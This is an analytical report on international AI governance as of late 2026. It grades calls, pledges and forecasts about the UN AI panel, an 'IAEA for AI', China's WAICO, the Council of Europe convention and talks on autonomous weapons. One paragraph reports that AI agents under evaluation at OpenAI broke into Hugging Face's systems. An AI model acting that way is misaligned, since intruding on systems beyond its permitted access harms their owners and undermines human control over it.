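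The American position is also less uniform than the vote suggests. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 but stayed away from the Dialogue's ceremonial launch that September, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* noted. A week after the February vote, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Yet two of the experts on the list came from the United States, IISD reported. A White House official also spoke at the Dialogue's first full session in July.

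### The first report and the first Global Dialogue

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's figures on concentration, according to which the United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The panel's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI capabilities.

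Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Mila, Bengio's research institute, noted that the panel found the evidence on AI's macroeconomic effects and environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions. In the UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the report a "downpayment" delivered "in record time". The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

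The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also shown that it can react to events. Its planned briefs were on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The first one it published, on 21 September, instead covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as an "advance unedited version". Briefs can be published faster than the annual report but go through less scientific scrutiny, as the Council on Foreign Relations observed.

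Attendance figures for the July session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, some two dozen or more of the 193 member states were absent, although Tanner and colleagues wrote that all of them sat at the same table.

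The governments that attended did not agree on what the forum is for. In the consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The EJIL: Talk! article compared the national statements and found a split on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. According to the article, access to AI technology was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

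The Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the two co-chairs, had said in remarks published by the ITU that Geneva "should spark AI's San Francisco moment", presumably referring to the 1945 conference where governments signed the UN Charter. The Geneva meeting produced nothing comparable. In a summary of the discussion published in September, the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

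The next session may have to produce more. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Unlike the first pair of co-chairs, they are instructed by Resolution 79/325 to hold talks among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas".

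### How the UN panel differs from the IPCC

| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to it | 195 governments | 40 experts from 37 countries |
| Who appoints the experts | Governments elect a leadership, which selects the authors | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it |
| Who sets the working rules | A plenary of all member governments | Mostly the panel itself |
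| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The panel; the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings |
| How often it reports | A full assessment every five to seven years | Once a year, with briefs in between |

The row on approval matters most. No government has approved the UN panel's findings, so a minister who dislikes them can dismiss them as the work of 40 individuals. But the panel avoids the long approval sessions that slow the IPCC down, and no single government can weaken a sentence. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic to reach political compromise.

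It is less clear how independent the panel will remain. Oweke recalled that governments had not wanted to entrust its secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Yet that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel maintains that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. In February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Such rules make it much easier for outsiders to check a claim of independence.

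The IPCC's assessment cycles take five to seven years, but its first assessment was much faster. The IPCC was founded in 1988, held its first session that November, and completed the assessment 21 months later, in August 1990. The UN panel produced a preliminary report four months after its first meeting, and will have taken 14 months to produce the comprehensive one if it is ready for the New York session. That would still be faster than the IPCC, though the comparison somewhat favors the panel because the IPCC also needed governments to approve its text.

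### The design that experts recommended in 2024

Pouget and colleagues published their paper in August 2024, a month before the Compact, after a workshop with specialists in AI and international relations. They argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government at once. They proposed two bodies instead. The UN would run a slow, broad assessment in which governments would take part, much as they do in the IPCC. A separate organisation would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, written by independent scientists.

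They considered three hosts for the yearly report and found a weakness in each. The network of national AI safety institutes had close contact with developers but included few countries. The OECD had long experience with annual technical reports, but China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was independent and inclusive but depended on funding for individual projects. They did not recommend the UN as host because they doubted it could match the technical depth of a specialised body.

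The General Assembly nevertheless created a version of it at the UN. The panel is independent of governments, reports every year and covers many topics, including the risks of advanced AI. The closest precedent in the paper is the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Its scientists report to the General Assembly, and governments comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

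The safety report has continued outside the UN, as they advised. Independent experts now produce two reports, and Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Governments still have no process for negotiating a scientific text on AI.

They also warned that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win political legitimacy. The fear of dilution looks exaggerated so far, because the panel devoted its first brief to the loss of human control over AI. Legitimacy is harder to judge. The American vote shows that the panel's independence did not reassure the most sceptical government, but the United States objected to any UN role, so it would probably have opposed a government-run panel too.

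Pouget and colleagues made one actual forecast in the paper, writing that early signs suggested the Compact would include a scientific panel when governments adopted it in September. Governments adopted the Compact 26 days later, with the panel included. The forecast counts as correct, but it was easy to make because recent drafts already contained the proposal.

### Grading the UN panel

| Statement | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
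|---|---|---|---|
| There should be an IPCC for AI | Call | Not met: governments neither belong to the panel nor approve its text | Met: it assesses published research for governments |
| Independent experts should form an international panel on AI safety (2023) | Call | Partly met: the panel exists, but safety is only one of its subjects | Met |
| The UN will set up a panel and start a Dialogue (Compact, 2024) | Pledge | Met | Met |
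| The panel will report every year, and the Dialogue will meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 (resolution 79/325) | Pledge | Undecided until May 2027 | Met |
| The Compact will include a panel (Pouget and colleagues, 2024) | Forecast | Met | Met |
| Geneva should be AI's "San Francisco moment" (2026) | Call | Not met | Not met |

The two pledges in the table did better than the May 2019 pledge, partly because UN member states promised things they could deliver by their own vote, whereas Canada and France had promised a launch that depended on other governments. The resolution also required little, and a Dialogue that meets for two days and ends with a summary is easy to deliver.

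Some of those who called for an IPCC for AI got roughly what they asked for, despite the "not met" in the top row, because they wanted the IPCC's function, not its slow approval by governments. Reporting is also more frequent than Luke Kemp and others proposed, since they suggested a full assessment only every three years. If that interval reflects what they thought governments would accept, they underestimated the pace. The first comprehensive report will test this better than the preliminary one, which the panel produced in four months.

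How long either body will last is uncertain. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year but sets locations for only two sessions. Participants in a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues understood the Dialogue to have a mandate for only one more session. Under the resolution, the General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, which it plans to do in September 2027. The United States will then have another opportunity to call a vote.

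## Calls for an IAEA for AI and other global agencies

Proposals for a world AI organisation date back to at least 2017, and many ask for much more than a panel that writes reports. As of December 2026, no global agency has the power to inspect AI developers. The closest thing to a world AI organisation is the one China is setting up in Shanghai. It has 38 founding members but no inspectors, and its founding agreement appears to be one ratification short of taking effect. Most people who called for an agency did not predict that governments would create one, so few of their statements could turn out to be wrong.

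### Academic proposals before ChatGPT

In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) argued that the world needed one international regulator for all applications of AI. Chidambaram discussed the benefits and drawbacks of such a body from both an idealistic and a pragmatic standpoint. The call fails under both readings because no worldwide body has authority over AI in general.

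In 2018, Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith made a more modest proposal for an International AI Organisation, where governments could discuss AI and agree on standards. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they put off the more concrete steps until the idea had found "sufficient support in the international community". They plainly did not take that support for granted, so it would be unfair to score the proposal as a forecast.

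Governments never founded the organisation, so on a strict reading the call is unmet. A more lenient reading would score it as partly met, because three existing organisations took on much of the work.

### The OECD, UNESCO and G7 instruments

The OECD moved first, in May 2019, when its members and six other countries adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence with five principles for trustworthy AI and five policy recommendations for governments. A month later the G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it. The OECD revised the text in 2024 (Magliveras, 2026).

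UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All 193 UNESCO members adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time. The text goes further than the OECD's. For example, it says governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and should report on what they have done to implement the Recommendation.

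At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders began a process that led that October to a set of principles and a code of conduct for companies developing the most advanced AI systems. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD manages the questionnaire but has no power to inspect companies to verify their answers.

A government that wants to discuss AI or borrow a set of principles therefore has many options. The three texts achieve the easier part of what the early proposals called for, but they do almost nothing to establish Chidambaram's regulator because all three are voluntary.

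### The forecast that governance would stay fragmented

In January 2020, Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether one central body would be better than several separate ones. They looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes, such as trade, where the World Trade Organization handles most of the rules.

They found good arguments for and against a central body. Such a body has more political weight and is cheaper to deal with, which matters to small countries that cannot send diplomats to a dozen forums. But central bodies take a long time to set up and are hard to change afterwards, which is a serious weakness when the technology moves quickly. They also have to trade off strict rules against wide membership. When there are many forums, governments can take an issue to whichever suits them best, which can weaken the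 rules but can also get around a deadlock.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than none because governments would be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to persist "for now" and recommended watching whether existing efforts organised themselves or proved insufficient.

That expectation is a forecast, and almost seven years later it counts as correct under both readings. "For now" is vague, but the forecast would have been wrong if governments had founded a central AI organisation in 2021. Still, Cihon and colleagues were predicting the likelier outcome, since no major power was then sponsoring a central regulator.

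The answer to their other question, about self-organisation, is mixed. The OECD has become something of a hub. It manages the G7 questionnaire, it absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. The institutions have therefore coordinated quite well on vocabulary and principles, but there has been very little checking of what developers do for them to coordinate.

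### OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General in 2023

The idea of an inspecting agency reached a wide audience six months after the release of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for projects to build AI systems far more capable than human experts.

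The proposed agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on risks to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies could start by adopting some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law.

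Some of the preliminary steps have happened, but the international step has not followed. Leading developers have published safety policies and let government institutes test some of their models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models and lets the European Commission evaluate those models.

OpenAI forecast that the world would "eventually" need such an agency, which could be true even if governments never create one. The only timeframe nearby is a remark that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, which would suggest that the need becomes pressing by 2033 at the latest. A grader should mark the forecast as undecided.

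The name "IAEA for AI" is also slightly misleading. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot forbid anyone to build a reactor or decide how many a country may run. The agency OpenAI described could restrict deployment, so on a strict reading even an exact copy of the IAEA would fall short of it.

Guterres took up the comparison within weeks, telling reporters in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body, and listed the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible models.

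Those three do very different jobs, so almost any outcome could fit Guterres's July statement. Neither his June nor his July statement was a forecast. The scientific panel of 2025 satisfies the July statement on a lenient reading, but the June statement remains unmet because the panel has no inspectors.

### Why the UN's advisory body did not recommend an agency

In its final report, Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body identified three main gaps in existing efforts: many countries had no say, initiatives were poorly coordinated, and few led to action. An inspectorate would not have closed any of them. Besides the panel and the policy dialogue, the advisory body proposed a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

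The report did say that governments might have to consider a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks from AI became more serious and more concentrated.

This position is sensible but hard to score, because the advisory body did not say how serious the risks would have to become or who would decide that they had. One reader could think the condition was already met in 2026, while another could still think decades later that it had not been. A grader can record that governments followed the advice, since the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 created no agency.

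### The American refusal and the renewed calls

The United States ruled out the idea much more bluntly a year later. In September 2025 White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He later repeated the message in New Delhi. The General Assembly could appoint a scientific panel over American objections, but an agency would need American consent to carry out inspections in the United States.

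The refusal did not end the calls. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman said again that the world might need something like the nuclear agency to coordinate on AI. As in his original statement nearly three years earlier, he gave no date. In August, Magliveras argued that AI has to be regulated globally because private companies do most of the development. He thought that the UN should have taken on this role and that its failure to do so left an opening for newcomers, mainly China.

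### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Going from proposal to signing in under a year is very quick for a new international organisation.

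The original signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reported. By 9 November a Chinese spokesman counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership. Magliveras thinks some states and groups of states, such as the EU, will never want to join, because they already have their own rules.

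The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, in a decision published by Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it twelve days later and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). One more ratification would therefore bring the agreement into force.

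Magliveras sets out what the organisation may do, article by article. Its functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- help countries build up their own AI capacity
- align national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source development
- support the UN's work on AI governance and cooperate with other international organisations

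The organisation's remit excludes military AI, and its listed functions do not include inspection. The Chinese spokesman quoted by Yicai said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. This is much closer to what Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed than to what OpenAI proposed. Once the agreement is in force, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's 2018 call will arguably count as "met" on a lenient reading, though they may not have expected this sponsor.

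A Council of all members makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. Magliveras points out that if only three countries had ratified at the start, two of them could hold a valid meeting and take decisions for a "world" organisation. He adds that one vote would be enough, which is true only if the other country abstains. The problem shrinks as more members ratify, but ratification has no deadline.

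The money can come from members, other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the gifts do not distort the organisation's purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling the organization "an important milestone in the history of AI development", and reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, saw the potential for it to become a leading international institution. Tokayev's statement can't be scored, because a claim about potential stays true whatever happens. The headline's claim that the organization is the first of its kind is debatable, because the Global Partnership on AI has brought governments together since 2020, though without a treaty.

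The new organisation seems more likely to add to the fragmentation than to end it. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which works on the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Kazakhstan has joined both. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. This arrangement may suit smaller countries, but it does nothing to bring the two superpowers under one set of inspectors.

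### What inspection would need

An inspection agency needs objects it can count, access to the places where they are kept, and a party willing to let inspectors in. AI resembles nuclear technology to a different degree on each of these requirements.

**An object to count.** Nuclear inspectors do a kind of bookkeeping with uranium and plutonium:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

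If a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should end the year with 510 kg. If inspectors measure only 502 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors at a large plant can make a gap of this size hard to detect, but the method works in principle because removing plutonium reduces the amount left in the store.

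The bookkeeping doesn't work for AI models because they are files. A thief or a government can take a perfect copy and leave the original in place, so the inventory still balances. This is why OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use instead. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied like files, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

An inspector who knew how many chips a site had could work out the largest training run it could have done. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A site with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, does 4 × 10¹⁸ a second in total and would reach that threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A site with 100 such chips would need almost eight years, so an agency could reasonably ignore it.

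A count of chips does not show whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both. According to OpenAI's own statement, the cost of building superintelligence also falls every year and more and more groups are trying, so a fixed threshold would miss more each year. The nuclear agency, by contrast, has been able to keep its 8 kg threshold for decades.

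The IAEA relies on each state to declare its nuclear sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting routinely. In response, the agency's board approved a model in 1997 for additional agreements that give inspectors wider access, but each state still has to accept one.

Large data centres are probably easier to find than a small enrichment plant, because they use as much electricity as a city and need a lot of cooling equipment. But AI is harder to inspect once inspectors are inside. An inspector can weigh and seal a container of plutonium without learning how to design a bomb. Testing a model properly means running it, perhaps with its safeguards off, and anyone who could copy the file would have the company's whole product. Inspectors could run their tests on the developer's own machines,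 but then they would need proof that the developer had given them the right model. Researchers are working on chips and software that could supply such proof, but an agency founded today could not rely on them.

The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on whether countries would be willing to accept inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted it partly because they got help with nuclear power in return, and partly because their neighbours accepted it too. The recognised nuclear powers never had to open all their sites. The arrangement worked reasonably well because its main purpose was to stop other countries from building bombs.

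An AI agency on the same terms would be nearly useless. By the UN panel's figures, if the United States and China were exempt, inspectors could examine only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The countries with the most to inspect also have the least need for the technology or money that an agency could offer.

Arms control between the superpowers may be a better precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile sites. No world agency was involved, and each side accepted inspections because it could inspect the other in return. If inspection of AI ever starts, it could well start this way, and a grader would then have to decide whether a two-country arrangement counts as "something like an IAEA". It probably would under the lenient reading, given the rule that a recognisable version must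 do the main job.

### The IAEA's own timetable

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The years that followed are a useful comparison for the period since OpenAI's statement of May 2023.

| Step | Date | Time since Eisenhower's speech | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments approve the agency's Statute | October 1956 | 2 years 10 months | April 2026 |
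| The Statute takes effect | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | January 2027 |
| The agency adopts its first inspection rules | January 1961 | 7 years 2 months | July 2030 |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | March 1970 | 16 years 3 months | August 2039 |
| The board approves wider inspection rights | May 1997 | 43 years 5 months | October 2066 |

The IAEA existed for more than three years before it had any inspection rules, and its first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Full safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, became a general requirement only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries adopted them slowly. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did not accept them until the 1990s. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty.

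Eisenhower did not get quite what he asked for either. He wanted the nuclear powers to give the agency material from their stockpiles, which it would store and distribute for peaceful use, but that large common store never came about. A grader in 1961 would have marked his proposal "met" or "not met" depending on how strict they were.

On timing alone, it is too early to call the idea of an AI agency a failure. Even at the IAEA's pace, the founding treaty would not take effect until next month, and serious inspections would be more than a decade away.

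Measuring progress on an AI agency from OpenAI's proposal, as if it were equivalent to Eisenhower's, overstates it. Eisenhower led one of the two nuclear superpowers, while OpenAI is a company. The Soviet Union held back at first but joined the negotiations before the text was final. It would be fairer to count from a formal proposal by Washington or Beijing, but no leading AI power has proposed an inspecting agency. Governments have not begun to negotiate one either, whereas at the same point in the nuclear case they had already approved a Statute.

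A closer match may be the American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN in 1946. It would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority with strong powers. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan was abandoned within a few years. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, was much weaker, and the authority Baruch described has never existed. Someone who predicted in 1946 that the world would eventually get such an agency would have been right about the agency, after eleven years, but wrong about its powers. The United States could soften its 2025 refusal as the Soviet Union softened its position, but this history supports hopes for a weak AI agency more than for one that can restrict deployment.

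### Who forecast an agency and who asked for one

People on forecasting platforms have estimated the probability that an inspecting agency will exist before 2030, but none of the prominent statements here predicts one by a given date.

| Statement | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be one regulator for all uses of AI (Chidambaram, 2017) | Call | Not met | Not met |
| There should be an International AI Organisation (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) | Call | Not met | Partly met: the OECD and UNESCO do much of the work |
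| Fragmentation will persist for now (Cihon and colleagues, 2020) | Forecast | Met | Met |
| The world will probably need an inspecting agency eventually (OpenAI, 2023) | Forecast of a need | Undecided | Undecided |
| An AI agency inspired by the IAEA would be welcome (Guterres, June 2023) | Call | Not met | Not met |
| Governments should not create an agency yet (UN advisory body, 2024) | Call | Met | Met |
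| Governments should found a World AI Cooperation Organization (China, 2025) | Call | Undecided: the agreement is not in force | Met |

The only clear forecast about institutions came from people who expected no change. Erdélyi and Goldsmith waited for support, Guterres pointed out that the decision was not his, and OpenAI said "eventually", which suggests that they knew how unlikely a quick agreement was. China's proposal is the exception, because China could offer a headquarters, money and a first ratification, and the proposal required other members to give up almost nothing.

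## Binding treaties and the dates set for them

Expectations about treaties are easier to score than those about agencies because people have set dates for treaties. The Council of Europe gave its negotiators until November 2023 to write a convention on AI, and ministers adopted the text six months later. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but states have not yet agreed even to negotiate one. A campaign backed by scientists and former leaders asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, which they are very unlikely to do in the few weeks left.

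### From a feasibility study to a convention

The Council of Europe prepared its convention in two stages. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, but gave it no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The new committee reported in December 2020 that existing law left gaps, and a year later it listed possible elements of a treaty.

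A second committee had that mandate and first met in April 2022. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. The negotiators settled the text in March 2024, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May.

The November 2023 deadline counts as a pledge because the governments that set it also controlled the negotiations. They missed the date, so the pledge fails under the strict reading, but it passes under the lenient one. The delay was shorter than that of Canada and France, which launched their AI panel ten months late.

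When the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, hoped that it would be ratified quickly and take effect as soon as possible. Ten parties signed that day. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, seven more signed over the following year and four after that. The latest, as of late October, was Albania on 15 June 2026. Of the Council's members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed.

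The EU is still the only party to have ratified. It did so during the ministers' session in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe.

Pejčinović Burić gave no date, but "quickly" can be compared with earlier treaties. The Council's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001, needed five ratifications, three of them from Council members, as the AI convention does. It had four ratifications after 27 months, which is the AI convention's present age, and took effect after 31 months. The Council's 1981 data protection convention also needed five ratifications and took four years and eight months to enter into force. At that pace, the AI convention would enter into force in May 2029.

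Two treaties are weak evidence for a forecast, but they suggest that the AI convention is moving slowly and has not stalled. Expecting it to be in force by the end of 2026 was too optimistic, though 2028 or 2029 would still be a reasonable expectation.

### One treaty, two verdicts

The score for a treaty forecast can depend entirely on which step the grader counts as the treaty's arrival. Suppose a forecaster in early 2022 gave a 70% chance of a binding international treaty on AI by the end of 2024. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if the grader counts the treaty as having arrived by then and 0.49 if not.

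| Step that counts as arrival | Date | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the text | 17 May 2024 | Right | 0.09 |
| The text opens for signature | 5 September 2024 | Right | 0.09 |
| The first party ratifies | 15 May 2026 | Wrong | 0.49 |
| The treaty enters into force | Not yet | Wrong | 0.49 |

Officials and journalists have called the convention a binding treaty since 2024. They are right about the type of document, but as of December 2026 it does not bind anyone, including the EU.

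If the forecaster named a step, the grader should use it. If not, the grader should require entry into force under the strict reading, because that is when a treaty becomes binding on its parties. Under the lenient reading, the grader can accept a text that is open for signature.

### What the exemptions leave out

Even if the treaty entered into force, it would still be unclear whether it was the one expected, because its duties depend on who is using the AI, as with facial recognition.

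- A police force that uses it is covered, and so is a company that runs the system on the police's behalf.
- A supermarket that uses it to spot shoplifters is covered in full only if its country has chosen to apply the convention's principles to private companies. Otherwise the country must deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures".
- An intelligence service can be left out, because parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. Those activities must still respect international law.
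- An army is outside the convention altogether. The Council of Europe's founding Statute excludes national defence from its work.

States must choose how the convention applies to companies when they sign or ratify it. Only three have chosen. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify, so it is still unclear what the convention would require of a company in Britain, Japan or the United States.

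The first committee's 2021 list of elements treated public and private users of AI much more alike than the treaty ministers adopted. A forecaster who relied on that list would have expected a treaty with stronger powers, even if they got the date right.

The exemption for companies matters less in the EU, where the convention would add little for a company that already has to comply with the AI Act. It matters more in countries with few AI laws, where the convention might have been the main source of new duties. The national security exemption matters nearly everywhere, because security services are among the users of AI that most worry human rights lawyers.

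An expectation of "a treaty on AI and human rights" is met on a lenient reading. An expectation that the treaty would hold companies to the same rules as governments is at best partly met, and one that it would restrain the security services is not met.

### The talks on autonomous weapons and their deadlines

The 2015 open letter called for a ban on autonomous weapons but gave no date. In 2018 campaigners urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to open treaty negotiations in 2019, but that year the parties adopted eleven non-binding principles instead. They again failed to agree to negotiate at their five-yearly review conference in 2021.

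Guterres set the best-known deadline in July 2023. In his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, he asked UN member states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. He repeated the appeal that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

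The date was ambitious but had some logic. The next review conference was due in 2026, and in November 2023 the parties told an expert group to draft elements of an instrument, preferably by the end of 2025. Political support was also broad, with 166 states voting for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and three against.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The main proposal allowed until 2028.

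Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of that proposal as it weakened.

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
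| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is not neutral. But his account of the sequence of events fits what others reported. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story from the Friday, describes Russian delegates repeatedly raising objections and proposing minor amendments, and a draft that already put off legally binding rules. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions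 from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind.

Assessments of the result differed. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces both a news report calling it a minimal consensus and a Swiss foreign ministry release calling it a significant step forward. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference, so the ministry was partly judging its own work. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

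The ministry has a point, because earlier mandates covered only "elements" of an instrument and this one covers the instrument itself. But The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* noted that the result need not be a treaty, so a grader should record the mandate as a pledge to draft an instrument of some kind by 2028.

Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, already counts Guterres's deadline as missed. If "by 2026" means by the end of the year, 26 days remain, but the outcome is clear in practice because the conference is over and drafting has yet to start. Even on a lenient reading, the deadline has not been met, since there is no text.

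### Why Strasbourg produced a text and Geneva did not

The Geneva talks work by consensus, whereas the Committee of Ministers in Strasbourg can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. The ministers prefer to agree, but they can outvote a lone opponent. Under the Strasbourg rule, 86 of the 128 parties in Geneva would be enough to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters, which would be 12 more than needed if all of them were parties to the convention.

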